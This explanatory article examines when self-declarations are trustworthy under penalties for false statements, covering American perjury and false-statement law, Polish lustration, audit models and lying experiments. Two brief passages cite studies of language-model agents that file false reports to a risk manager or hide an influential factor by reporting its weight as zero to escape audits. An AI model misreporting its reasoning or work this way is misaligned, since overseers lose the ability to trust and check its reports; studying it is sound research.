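# Reliability of self-declarations when false statements are punished

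## What is a self-attestation, and when is it informative?

A self-attestation is a formal statement by a person or organisation about its own past conduct or present compliance. Governments, regulators and employers collect many such statements, mostly because asking is cheaper than investigating, and they usually set a penalty for lying. The Allied authorities in Germany after 1945 used self-attestations to ask people about Nazi ties, and lawmakers have begun to require safety statements from companies that build AI systems.

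Self-attestations come in two kinds. In a declaration of non-involvement, declarants state that they did not belong to, work for or take part in something. For example, a traveller may tick "no" on an entry form that asks about past terrorist activity. In a compliance attestation, declarants state that they meet a rule or standard. For example, a landlord may sign a form saying that every smoke alarm in the building works. People nearly always know whether they joined an organisation, but the landlord may sign in good faith without having tested any of the alarms.

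An honest signer and a liar hand in identical forms, so a signed form is informative only to the extent that liars are less willing to sign it than honest people are. Legislators punish false statements to create that difference.

### What the law punishes

A legislature that objects to some conduct can punish the conduct itself. It can also require people to file a declaration and penalise those who don't. Finally, it can punish false statements in the declaration, whether or not the conduct is unlawful. Here, "false-declaration sanction" means only the penalty for a false statement.

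All three targets appear in the history behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryson v. United States* (1969). From 1947 a trade union could bring cases before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections and complaints against employers, only if each of its officers had filed an affidavit denying membership of, or affiliation with, the Communist Party. If an officer did not file, the union lost access to the Board, and an officer who filed falsely could be prosecuted. A jury convicted Bryson, a union officer, in 1955, and he received five years' imprisonment and a $10,000 fine. The affidavit law did not make party affiliation itself an offence. Judges on an earlier appeal wrote that it "merely proscribes false swearing" (vLex's *Bryson v United States*). Congress criminalised the conduct only in 1959, when it replaced the affidavit with a provision that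 made it a crime for a current or recent party member to hold union office. The Supreme Court later struck that provision down as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes named or identifiable people without a trial.

Bryson argued that the affidavit requirement had been unconstitutional, so he should not be punished for lying. The majority declined to decide whether the requirement was valid. Justice Harlan wrote that citizens have ways to challenge a question, but "lying is not one of them", and that a person may refuse to answer or answer honestly. Justice Douglas, in a dissent that Justice Black joined, replied that Congress can punish such lies only where they obstruct a lawful function of the agency. On the majority's view, a person can be punished for a false declaration even if the rule requiring it is invalid.

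### Forms of the sanction

The oldest form is perjury, which requires an oath or its written equivalent, a signature under penalty of perjury. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that under American federal law, a declarant commits perjury if he wilfully states something material that he does not believe to be true, and he faces up to five years in prison. The general perjury statute also keeps a traditional two-witness requirement, which makes proof harder.

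False-statement offences do not require an oath. The main American one, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, covers any material falsehood in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It carries the same five-year maximum as perjury, or eight years in cases that involve terrorism or certain sex offences. Fines can reach $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. A falsehood is material if it could have influenced the official decision, and prosecutors need not show that it did. Scores of narrower statutes cover particular documents, such as passport applications, loan applications, Medicare claims and mine safety documents. Courts have convicted corporations under section 1001 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, rarely if ever for testimonial perjury, so the unsworn offence matters more for organisations.

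A false "no", with nothing added, can be enough for a conviction. Several lower courts once excused suspects who simply denied guilt when an investigator questioned them, but the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine in 1998. Justice Department policy is still not to charge most such suspects. The policy does not protect people who falsely answer "no" when seeking a government benefit, and many people who fill in official forms are seeking one.

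When a false claim involves public money, the state can sue instead of prosecuting. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who knowingly makes a false claim on federal funds owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, the total recovered that year was the highest in the Act's history, and more than $5.7 billion of it came from health care. Private whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits on the government's behalf. A whistleblower whose suit succeeds typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

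Other sanctions take away the position the declarant wanted. In Poland, candidates for the highest public offices who were born before 1 August 1972 must state whether they collaborated with the communist security services. A false answer may exclude them from public office for several years, as the Institute of National Remembrance's *The Vetting Office* (2021) explains. Licensing bodies can likewise withdraw a licence obtained with a false application.

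### The knowledge requirement

Most of these sanctions apply only if the declarant knew, or under some laws should have known, that the statement was false. The Sixth Circuit's *False Statements to the United States Government*, a set of model jury instructions from a federal appeals court, requires in section 1001 cases that the defendant knew both that the statement was false and that the conduct was unlawful, though not which provision it broke. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, and the same court upheld a conviction on evidence that the defendant had deliberately ignored a high probability that a food stamp application contained a falsehood. The False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" in the U.S. Code (2010) is broader, covering reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance.

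Vague rules make this requirement harder to meet, particularly in compliance attestations. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of reporting their higher retail prices to public insurance programmes as their "usual and customary" prices, while many customers paid discounted ones. A lower court had held that the chains could not have lied "knowingly" if some reasonable reading of the phrase supported their figures, even if they believed the figures were wrong. The justices unanimously rejected that test and held that whether a defendant lied knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. Under the lower court's test, a signed claim would have shown little more than that some reasonable reading of the rules supported it.

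The wording of the question sets another limit. A person cannot knowingly give a false answer to a question that has no settled meaning, and American courts will not convict on a fundamentally ambiguous one. A literally true answer is not perjury either, even if it is evasive. The Congressional Research Service describes the case of a witness named Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but it left out his own former account. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction and told questioners to ask better questions. Bryson's jury acquitted him of lying about being a "member" of the party but convicted him of lying about being "affiliated" with it. If the form had asked only about membership, prosecutors could not have proved his denial false.

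Some legislatures have made false declarations easier to prosecute. In Britain, giving false information to the registrar of companies used to be an offence only if the person did so knowingly or recklessly. Kingsley Napley (2018), a London law firm, reported that many directors had been prosecuted for filing late, but that the registry believed Kevin Brewer was the first it had seen prosecuted for filing something false. Brewer had set up a company with the politician Vince Cable as a director, without Cable's knowledge, and then wrote to tell him. Part 1 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a basic offence of filing false information "without reasonable excuse", which carries a fine. Knowingly filing false information is now a separate, aggravated offence under Section 1112A of the *Companies Act 2006*. The new wording took effect on 4 March 2024 (Better Regulation,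 *General false statement offences*, 2024).

If only deliberate lies are punished, a declaration can be at most as reliable as the declarant's own knowledge. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a landlord who wrongly believes that his alarms work. Punishing any false statement made without a "reasonable excuse" gives him some reason to test them before he signs, but it also exposes careless people to punishment, as well as dishonest ones.

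### Measuring informativeness

The informativeness of a declaration is how far it should change the recipient's estimate of the facts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For a denial of involvement, the quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share of the innocent who deny) ÷ (share of the involved who deny)

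The recipient starts with some odds that a given person is innocent and multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that 1,000 people make a declaration, that 100 of them were involved, and that all 900 innocent people truthfully deny involvement. Before reading any form, an official should put the chance that a given person was involved at 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of innocence. If 90 of the 100 involved people also deny it, the ratio of the innocent group's denial rate to the involved group's is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the odds rise to 10 to 1. Counting gives the same result, since 90 of the 990 denials are false, so a denial lowers the chance of involvement only from 10% to 9.1%. If only 20 of the involved people deny it, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, the odds rise to 45 to 1, and the chance of involvement falls to 2.2%.

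How many of the people involved will lie depends on what they gain, the penalty for lying, and the chance of getting caught. The arithmetic is the same whatever their reasons for lying.

It also shows why a high share of true declarations proves little. The table varies how many of 1,000 declarants are involved and how many of those involved lie, while every innocent person still tells the truth.

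| Involved | Involved who deny | Declarations that are true | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Chance of involvement after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 91% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 98% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 99% | 1 | 1% |
| 500 | 100 | 90% | 5 | 16.7% |

With only 10 people involved, 99% of the declarations are true even though every guilty person lied, and the official learns nothing from them. With 500 involved, only 90% are true, yet each denial is substantial evidence of innocence. If an agency reports that "99% of declarations were accurate", the figure may mainly reflect how few people were involved. In the bottom row, where half the population took part, a denial with a ratio of 5 still leaves a one-in-six chance that the person was involved, which may be too much risk for a sensitive post.

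A more useful figure is the admission rate, the share of involved people who admit their involvement. An official cannot calculate it from the forms alone. If 10 people admit involvement and 990 deny it, there might be 10 involved people who all told the truth, 100 of whom 10% did, or 500 of whom 2% did. To tell which, the official needs an estimate of the number involved that does not come from the declarants, such as one based on a captured membership file.

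Checking a random sample of denials is enough to estimate the admission rate if the independent record is complete, but gaps in the record make declarants look more honest than they are. Suppose that 10 people admit and 990 deny, and the official checks 110 of the denials at random against a complete archive and finds 10 of them false. That implies about 90 false denials overall, so about 10 in 100 of those with something to admit did so. If the archive had lost half its files, the same check would find only about 5 false denials, which would lower the estimated total to 45 and raise the apparent admission rate to 18%.

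The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how honest declarations are. Brewer's lone case could mean that filings in the companies register are mostly honest or that nobody checks them.

Where people may decline to answer and forgo the job or benefit, some of the involved will stay away rather than admit involvement or lie. If 10 of the 100 involved people admit it, 70 do not apply and 20 deny it, the admission rate is only 10%, yet a denial has a ratio of 5, provided that the innocent all still apply. If half the innocent also stay away, out of principle or dislike of paperwork, the ratio drops to 2.5.

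### Two meanings of "exemption"

Immunity for admission, one of two different arrangements that writers on declarations call an "exemption", spares people some or all of the punishment if they truthfully admit involvement. The False Claims Act offers a partial version. A court may reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to no less than twice if the violator reports the violation before any proceedings have begun and without knowing of an investigation. Section 1001, however, has no safe harbour for someone who later corrects a false statement. Immunity can make a denial more informative by persuading people who would otherwise lie to admit involvement. If it persuaded 70 of the 90 liars in the first example, the likelihood ratio of a denial would rise from 1.1 to 5.

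A scope exemption frees some parties from the duty altogether. Poland's cut-off date of birth is a simple case that an official can check against a birth certificate. Many other scope exemptions depend on the party's own judgement that the rule does not cover it, and parties that judge themselves exempt usually file nothing. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 firms for a compliance attestation, and 100 of them break the rule. If 500 compliant firms and 80 rule-breakers decide they are exempt, and the other 420 firms all attest compliance, fewer than 5% of those attestations are false. But nearly 14% of the 580 firms that file nothing break the rule.

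A penalty for false declarations is hard to apply to a firm that files nothing, because the firm has made no statement that could be false. Prosecutors who charge concealment under section 1001 must first prove that the firm had a legal duty to disclose. Even if the firm was wrong about its exemption and had that duty, they would still have to show that it knew about the duty.

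## How large must the penalty be, and how likely the detection?

### When lying costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can check it or punish the sender if it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Broadly, the closer their interests, the more the sender can convey. A waiter can believe a diner who mentions a nut allergy, because people without allergies gain nothing by claiming one.

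An applicant for a government post wants officials to believe that he never worked for the secret police, whether or not he did. If officials trusted every denial, every former agent would deny involvement. Innocent applicants and former agents would then deny it equally often, so a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and officials would be wrong to trust it.

Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, proves a version of this for a regulator deciding which of two groups of producers should get more of a public service. Each group wants the service to favor it whatever the facts are, so simple, unverifiable reports cannot fully reveal the truth. If the regulator paid both groups whenever their reports agreed, honesty would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither group would gain by departing from it alone. But the groups could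 also collect the payment by always sending the same meaningless report.

### The former agent's dilemma

A penalty deters a liar only if he thinks he might be caught. Kaminski and Nalepa (2004), in *Judging Transitional Justice*, worked out how the penalty and the chance of exposure combine in lustration, the vetting of public officials for past links to a communist secret police. Under the Polish law they describe, a candidate who admitted such links could still hold office if the voters or the appointing body accepted him. A prosecutor checked denials against the secret police archives.

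In their model, a former agent knows what he did but not whether his file survives. If he admits his past, his payoff is C, the value to him of being publicly known as a collaborator. If he denies it and no file survives, he gets N and passes for innocent. If he denies it and the prosecutor finds a file, he gets L, because the public now knows him as both a collaborator and a liar. He likes N best and L least. Writing p for the probability that evidence against him exists, he does at least as well by admitting if

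C ≥ pL + (1 − p)N

which rearranges to

p ≥ (N − C) ÷ (N − L)

If N is set to 0, C and L measure how much worse off he is than after an undetected lie, and the threshold is C ÷ L.

If C = −2 and L = −10, the threshold is 0.2. An agent who thinks there is a 10% chance that his file survives expects a payoff of −1 from denial and −2 from admission, so he lies. At 30%, his expected payoff from denial falls to −3, so he admits. Either halving the penalty for admission (C = −1) or doubling the penalty for an exposed lie (L = −20) lowers the threshold to 0.1. In the model, a government can therefore get the same extra admissions by treating those who confess more mildly or by treating those who lie more harshly.

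L includes both the penalty for the false declaration and the loss the liar would have suffered by admitting the truth, since exposure brings that loss too. In the example, 2 of the 10 comes from the exposure of his past and 8 from having lied about it. The smallest extra penalty that makes admission worthwhile is the loss from admitting multiplied by (1 − p) ÷ p, which grows quickly as detection becomes less likely.

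| Detection probability | Smallest extra penalty for lying, as a multiple of the cost of admission |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If an applicant would lose a job worth $100,000 to him by admitting the truth, and he sees a 5% chance that a lie would be exposed, the penalty needed to deter him must be as bad for him as losing $1.9 million on top of the job. Few applicants could pay a fine that large. If the government let confessed collaborators keep their jobs, and admission brought only embarrassment that he would pay $10,000 to avoid, a penalty equivalent to $190,000 would be enough.

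The payoffs in the model are utilities, so they already include each person's attitude to risk. Doubling the maximum sentence therefore does not necessarily double L. For a politician, most of the harm may come from the conviction itself, and a second year in prison may add little.

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) use payoffs of the same form for a language-model trading agent that submits proposals to a risk manager for approval. They also include the cost of composing the report. If the trader gains 2 when a false report succeeds and loses 8 when it fails, the required detection probability is again 0.2. If the false report also costs 1 more to produce than an honest one, that probability falls to 0.1. (Their published inequality adds the extra cost instead of subtracting it, but their starting payoffs imply the lower figure.) The drop is a reason to ask for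 details. A landlord can tick a box about smoke alarms in a second, but inventing a dated test record for every flat takes work.

### When people disagree about the odds

The agent acts on what he believes about the archive, and Kaminski and Nalepa note that p can stand for his subjective estimate of the probability of detection. The admission rate is then the share of former agents whose estimate reaches the threshold.

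In a hypothetical group of 100 former agents, 40 think there is a 2% chance that evidence against them survives, 30 think 15%, 20 think 30% and 10 think 60%. The table shows which of them admit involvement under different payoffs, and how strongly a denial then indicates innocence if every innocent person denies involvement.

| Cost of admission | Cost of an exposed lie | Threshold | Admission rate | Likelihood ratio of a denial |
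|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 60% | 2.5 |

Halving the threshold once doubles the admission rate, but halving it again produces no more admissions, because the remaining 40 agents are almost sure that their files are gone. To reach them with penalties alone, the government would have to lower the threshold to 0.02. It might do better to change their minds about the archive. If it announced that it had found a new set of files, and these agents raised their estimates from 2% to 6%, the payoffs in the last row would lead all of them to admit.

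The mean estimate among the 100 agents, about 17%, can mislead. If they all held that belief, nobody would admit at a threshold of 0.2 and everybody would at 0.1.

Some governments have deliberately kept people from knowing whether there was evidence against them. Poles who asked to see their secret police files had to declare that they had been victims, not informers. The archive gave the same negative answer to applicants who had no file as victims and to those whose files implicated them as informers, so a former informer could not use a request to find out whether the archive had evidence against him. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which granted amnesty to perpetrators of political crimes who testified fully, held some investigative hearings in private and kept the names it heard there secret. A perpetrator deciding whether to apply could not be sure that nobody had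 named him.

### People on whom no file survives

Kaminski and Nalepa use the model to compare two ways of uncovering collaborators. In an evidence-based procedure, officials search archives or hear victims and name the people they find proof against, much as a court would. The Czech law worked this way, using the old secret police register as evidence. An incentive-based procedure offers immunity to people who admit their past, such as a lighter sentence or permission to stay in politics, while those who conceal it risk harsher treatment. Poland, Lithuania and Estonia passed lustration laws of this kind.

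They claim that an incentive-based procedure, unlike an evidence-based one, can reach people on whom no file survives. Suppose that files survive on 50 of the 100 agents, and that the agents' beliefs are unrelated to whose files survive. A perfect search of the archive uncovers 50 people. Under an incentive-based procedure with a 60% admission rate, 60 people come forward, about 30 of whom have no file. The prosecutor then catches the roughly 20 liars whose files exist. This uncovers 80 people and leaves 20 undetected. The total is 30 higher than under the archive search because about 30 people confessed to something that nobody could have proved.

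The gain depends on agents not knowing whether their files had survived. If they all knew, the 50 with files would admit, the other 50 would deny, and the procedure would uncover only agents whom an archivist could have found. Some agents probably did know. Kaminski and Nalepa cite a Polish newspaper report, based on an unnamed historian, that the secret police had let its most valuable agents destroy their own files. But such agents had usually been very active, and records of their work often survived in their victims' files, which the agents could not reach.

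The threat of punishment has no force where there were never any records to check declarations against. Czech officials tried to find out who had belonged to the People's Militia, the Communist Party's armed force, but they could not check the answers because there had never been a central register of members.

### What the model leaves out

In the simplest version, every former agent has the same C and L. In practice, how much an agent loses by admitting the truth depends on who is listening. A candidate whose voters would forgive him might have C = −1 and a threshold of 0.1, while a candidate whose career would end might have C = −8 and a threshold of 0.8. Kaminski and Nalepa accept that payoffs differ between people and say the model can easily accommodate this. But the differences affect who lies, because those with the most to lose from the truth are the most likely to deny it, and they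 may be the people applying for the most sensitive posts. The model also leaves out any dislike of lying, which would lead some people to admit even when the odds favour a denial.

The prosecutor is assumed to find only genuine files, but real files can be false. Ladislav Stros, a well-known Prague stage director, lost his clearance for a managerial post because the archive listed him as a collaborator. A Czechoslovak secret police officer had befriended his wife in 1967, and for the next ten years she told him whatever he wanted to know about Stros. The officer recorded Stros as the source and won promotion for it. Stros cleared his name only because his lawyer tracked down the retired officer and persuaded him to testify. His case arose under the evidence-based Czech law, but under a Polish-style law the same file would have made his truthful denial look like a lie. In the published version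 of their paper, Kaminski and Nalepa (2006) accept that both types of procedure are sensitive to falsified evidence.

An innocent person who suspects that such a file exists faces the same choice as a guilty one. He risks L if he truthfully denies involvement, and gets C if he falsely confesses. At a threshold of 0.2, he does better to confess if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that officials will find a forged file and believe it. At a threshold of 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. Changes that lead more guilty people to confess therefore also make false confessions more tempting, and a government can't tell true confessions from false ones by counting admissions.

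This problem also arises in plea bargaining, where a defendant gets a lighter sentence for pleading guilty. Nalepa (2008), in *To Punish the Guilty and Protect the Innocent*, adapted economic models of plea bargaining to compare confession-based with accusation-based procedures. She judged them by how often they punish innocent people and how often they clear guilty ones, and identified plausible conditions under which confession-based procedures do better.

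The model also requires a definition of involvement that people can apply to themselves. Under the Polish law, people had to declare whether they had consciously collaborated. A man who met an officer every month might sincerely say he had not, if he believes he told the officer nothing useful. The Czech register was even less clear because it listed agents together with people who had refused officers' approaches.

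### Why a harsher penalty cannot replace checking

In practice, raising the penalty does not make up for less detection in the way the formula predicts. Under the formula, a penalty ten times as large would offset a detection rate one-tenth as high. That trade would be attractive because checking costs money, while a legislature can raise a maximum penalty with a single vote.

Many declarants cannot pay. Jaag considers a regulator who audits reports at random and fines liars, and calculates the lowest audit probability that keeps people honest:

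audit probability = (G + δ) ÷ (F + G)

Here G is the gain from an undetected lie, F is the fine that the state can actually collect, and δ is a safety margin in case the regulator has underestimated the gain. With G = 2, F = 8 and no margin, the required audit probability is 0.2, the same as Kaminski and Nalepa's threshold. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.3. But if the declarant can pay only 2, the regulator must audit half of all reports even without a margin, however large the fine in the statute. A fixed maximum fine, such as those in recent AI safety laws, also means the regulator must audit more often, even when the company is rich, if the lie is worth much more to the company than the maximum.

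Deliberate lies are also hard to prove, so prosecutors seldom bring cases. *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (Cooter and Emons, 2000) reports that American federal prosecutors brought 87 perjury cases in 1997, out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases. If judges and juries demand stronger proof as the punishment grows, harsher penalties may achieve little. For example, if doubling the penalty halves the chance of conviction, the average penalty per lie stays the same.

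Harsh penalties also frighten honest people, who can be punished because of their own mistakes or other people's. Suppose an innocent declarant faces a 1% risk that officials will wrongly treat his denial as a lie. If anyone judged to have lied loses 10, his expected loss is 0.1, and he will probably accept the risk. If the loss is 200, his expected loss is 2, as much as a guilty person in the earlier example loses by confessing, and he may prefer not to apply. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) notes that a designer could easily secure honest reports by threatening cheats with an excessive penalty. The paper looks for schemes that need few checks and never punish a truthful person, partly because people make honest mistakes in their reports.

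A penalty for the conduct itself can make declarations less honest, because people have more to lose by admitting it. In Queensland, motorists caught speeding can nominate someone else as the driver. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied a sharp increase in the state's fines and penalty points and found that the higher points led more motorists to do this. They interpret this as strategic blame-shifting, though some of the extra nominations may have been true, since a car owner who used to accept a fine for a spouse's speeding might refuse to accept the points. The higher points also reduced speeding. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points where fines and penalty points both rose, but only slightly where fines alone rose. A government may therefore have to choose between deterring an offence and getting honest answers about it.

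### Who will check if everyone is honest?

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but in practice officials decide how much to check. Jaag points out that a regulator who expects only truthful reports has no reason to pay for an audit once the reports are in. If declarants foresee this, they have no reason to be truthful.

Suppose an office receives declarations from 1,000 people, 200 of whom were involved. An audit costs $100 and always uncovers a lie, and each uncovered lie is worth $1,000 to the office. Auditing a denial therefore pays only if more than 10% of denials are false. If all 200 involved people lie, 20% of denials are false, so the office audits every denial, and the involved people do better to admit. If nobody lies, the office stops auditing, and lying becomes safe. In the only stable outcome, about 89 of the involved people lie, which brings the share of false denials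 to the 10% threshold, and the office audits just enough denials to leave the involved people indifferent between lying and admitting. With the payoffs used earlier, C = −2 and L = −10, it audits 20% of them.

If the legislature now doubles the penalty for an exposed lie to 20, the office needs to audit only 10% of denials to keep involved people indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The higher penalty saves the office money, but the same number of people lie, so declarations are no more reliable. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had been involved, fewer than 10% of denials could be false, so the office would never audit and all 50 would lie, whatever the penalty.

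Suppose the office commits in advance to auditing slightly more than 20% of denials, with the lower penalty of 10. All 200 involved people admit their involvement, 800 denials remain, and the office carries out a little over 160 audits without finding a lie. Without the commitment, it would have carried out about 178 audits and still left some 70 lies undetected. However, the committed office's audits will look wasteful to anyone who judges them by the number of liars caught. If a finance ministry cuts them for that reason, people will begin to lie again.

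*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) analyses a similar problem in American accounting, though it concerns how hard auditors work rather than whether they lie. It compares peer review, in which the reviewer decides how much to check after seeing the audit report, with government inspection, in which the inspector commits to an amount beforehand. The peer reviewer checks in proportion to the chance that a clean report hides a failure. A larger penalty makes auditors more careful, which lowers that chance, so the reviewer checks less and part of the gain is lost. The government inspector does not cut back, because the amount of checking is already fixed.

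The drawback of this commitment is that the inspector in their model cannot act on private information. Gao and colleagues find that investors do better with the reviewer if his own signal about the audit is informative enough. By the same reasoning, an agency might do well to follow reliable tips about particular declarants, but it should fix its audit rate in advance if it has only the forms.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study agencies that commit to an audit policy in advance. One of their examples is an American benefit programme open only to people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide what to report. The applicants entitled to the least are the ones who lie. For example, if a false claim for $500 carries a $1,000 penalty and the agency audits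 30% of such claims, a liar keeps $200 on average, which tempts someone entitled to $100 but not someone entitled to $300.

In this model, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency, unlike in the example of the uncommitted office. This result depends on the agency's commitment, and it assumes that applicants know their own circumstances and that the agency punishes only false claims. Das and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, a fixed schedule of audit rates works as well for an agency as adjusting the rates to the overall pattern of claims.

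An agency's commitment can lose its benefit if lying makes an audit less likely. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this with language models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. If the verifier concentrates on the factors reported as important, a model can avoid scrutiny of an influential factor by reporting its weight as zero. Honesty is the best response when the chance of an audit does not depend on the report, but full independence is not necessary. In the paper's synthetic tests, honest reports did better than every distorted one once the verifier reserved at least 10% of its audits for checks unrelated to the report.

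A customs officer who searches only the bags of travellers who declare something will miss those who falsely declare nothing. The Polish law avoided this mistake by checking people who issued a denial and ending the procedure for anyone who made an admission.

### The price of owning up

In lustration, the conduct is in the past, so no penalty can prevent it. A regulator who collects compliance attestations also wants to discourage future violations, so she cannot forgive everyone who confesses. A factory that could dump waste and then report it without penalty would have little reason to stop.

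Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a violator who reports himself should pay a certain fine equal to the fine he could expect on average if he kept quiet, or very slightly less. With a $10,000 fine and a 5% chance of detection, that is $500. He pays the same on average as before, so deterrence does not weaken. The state saves the expense of investigating people who have confessed, and a violator who dislikes risk is better off with a certain $500 fine than with a small chance of a $10,000 one. The $500 fine is exactly at Kaminski and Nalepa's threshold, because 500 ÷ 10,000 is 0.05, the same as the chance of detection.

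Arun Malik reached a more cautious conclusion about polluting firms in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993). If firms report their own violations, the regulator can audit them less often but has to punish them more often, because every honest report of a violation leads to a penalty. Self-reporting therefore saves money only if penalties cost little enough to impose compared with audits. This may well be the case when the penalty is a standard fine, but not when each penalty requires a contested hearing.

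Both results concern a fine for the violation itself. A separate sanction for false statements lets the regulator charge more for an admission without driving violators to lie, provided she can prove that they knew the truth. If a false attestation adds $10,000 to the fine for a hidden violation, a violator facing a 5% chance of detection will confess at any price up to $1,000.

*Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023) starts from a similar problem with traffic fines, where offences far outnumber the officials who can pursue them. It calls extreme severity the "well-known count Dracula way" to enforce a rule with few enforcers, and looks for an alternative. It builds on a practice common in large cities, where an offender can pay a small, almost automatic fine to avoid a much more costly legal process.

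### A bond for the truth

A single statutory penalty for lying is too small for some declarants and needlessly large for others, because the right amount depends on what each gains and how likely the lie is to be exposed. Cooter and Emons criticize perjury law on this ground and propose a different penalty for court witnesses. The witness posts a sum of money as a bond and forfeits it if later evidence proves the testimony wrong, even if nobody proves that he lied. The size of the bond varies with his gain and with the chance that contrary evidence will turn up.

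In their numerical example, a witness has seen something unfavourable to his own interests but isn't sure of it. He can report truthfully, or misstate what he saw, how sure he is, or both. Later evidence will contradict an unfavourable report with probability 1/3 and a favourable one with probability 2/3.

| Testimony | Gain from testifying | Bond | Average loss of bond | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
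| Unfavourable, unsure (the truth) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Favourable, unsure | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unfavourable, sure | 11 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Favourable, sure | 17 | 33 | 22 | −5 |

No lie leaves a witness better off than the truth, and with slightly larger bonds, every lie would leave him worse off. The bond rises steeply with the certainty he claims, so exaggerating how sure he is also costs him money. A neutral witness, who gains nothing from testifying, should post no bond, because even a small risk of losing money might keep him away.

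Cooter and Emons would let the opposing party request the bond and pay a fair price for it, its size times the chance of forfeiture. The money must go to a third party such as the court, because a witness who received it would get back on average exactly what he stood to lose. They admit that both sides would be better off bypassing the court after the testimony, and they leave this bargaining problem unsolved. They hope that the threat of a request alone will usually keep witnesses honest, and that lenders might come to finance bonds as bail bondsmen finance bail.

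Bonds would remove two of the obstacles to high penalties, since the declarant has already paid and the other side does not have to prove intent. A witness could still leave things out, unless he also bonded a statement that he had omitted nothing relevant. A party to the case might also secretly promise to cover the witness's loss. The question must be precise enough for evidence to refute the answer. Cooter and Emons suggest asking an economist for his view of a firm's market share and whether at least half of the industrial economists at major universities would agree with it.

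An official could ask for a similar bond with a declaration of non-involvement, but the sums would soon become unmanageable. In the courtroom example, evidence later contradicts two lies in three, but if only one false denial in 50 were ever detected, the bond would have to be 50 times what the declarant gained by lying. Honest applicants would have to post the same amount. A former agent who knew that his file had burned could post any bond he could borrow, because he would be confident of getting it back.

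## Do people declare truthfully because of the penalty, or because someone checks?

Many people tell the truth even when they expect to gain by lying, unlike the former agents in Kaminski and Nalepa's model. An official who receives a truthful declaration cannot tell whether the declarant dislikes lying, fears the penalty, or assumes that the agency already has the answer on file. If the agency later loses the file, declarants who told the truth because of it will start to lie. Researchers have separated these motives by studying situations in which one is absent, or changes while the others stay the same.

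### Lies that nobody can detect

Economists and psychologists measure the dislike of lying on its own by using tasks with no penalty and no record. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays a dollar for each point. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, but the researcher can detect lying in a large group because honest reports would average about 3.5.

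*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 429 experimental treatments in 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With the die, that would mean an average report of about 4.1, whereas people who lied as much as possible would always report 6. Raising the stakes changed behaviour very little.

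People vary widely around the average. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, who introduced the die-roll task in *Lies in Disguise* (2013), estimated that 39% of their participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others claimed more than they had rolled but less than the maximum.

Suppose that people toss a coin in private and receive money only if they report heads. If they too gave up three-quarters of the possible gain, a quarter of those who tossed tails would claim heads, and a claim of heads would have a likelihood ratio of 4. If people cared only about money, everyone would claim heads and the ratio would be 1. So a declaration can be informative even if nobody will check it or punish a lie.

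This reluctance to lie probably does less to keep official declarations truthful. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to explain it and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Someone who reports a 6 invites suspicion, since only one honest roller in six gets one. A former agent who denies his past gives the same answer as nearly every innocent applicant, so he can lie without arousing suspicion. He also has a career at stake, whereas the participants in these experiments usually stood to gain a few dollars.

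People who apply for a post may also be more or less honest than average. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated at a dice task were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite among Danish students, so an official cannot assume either pattern.

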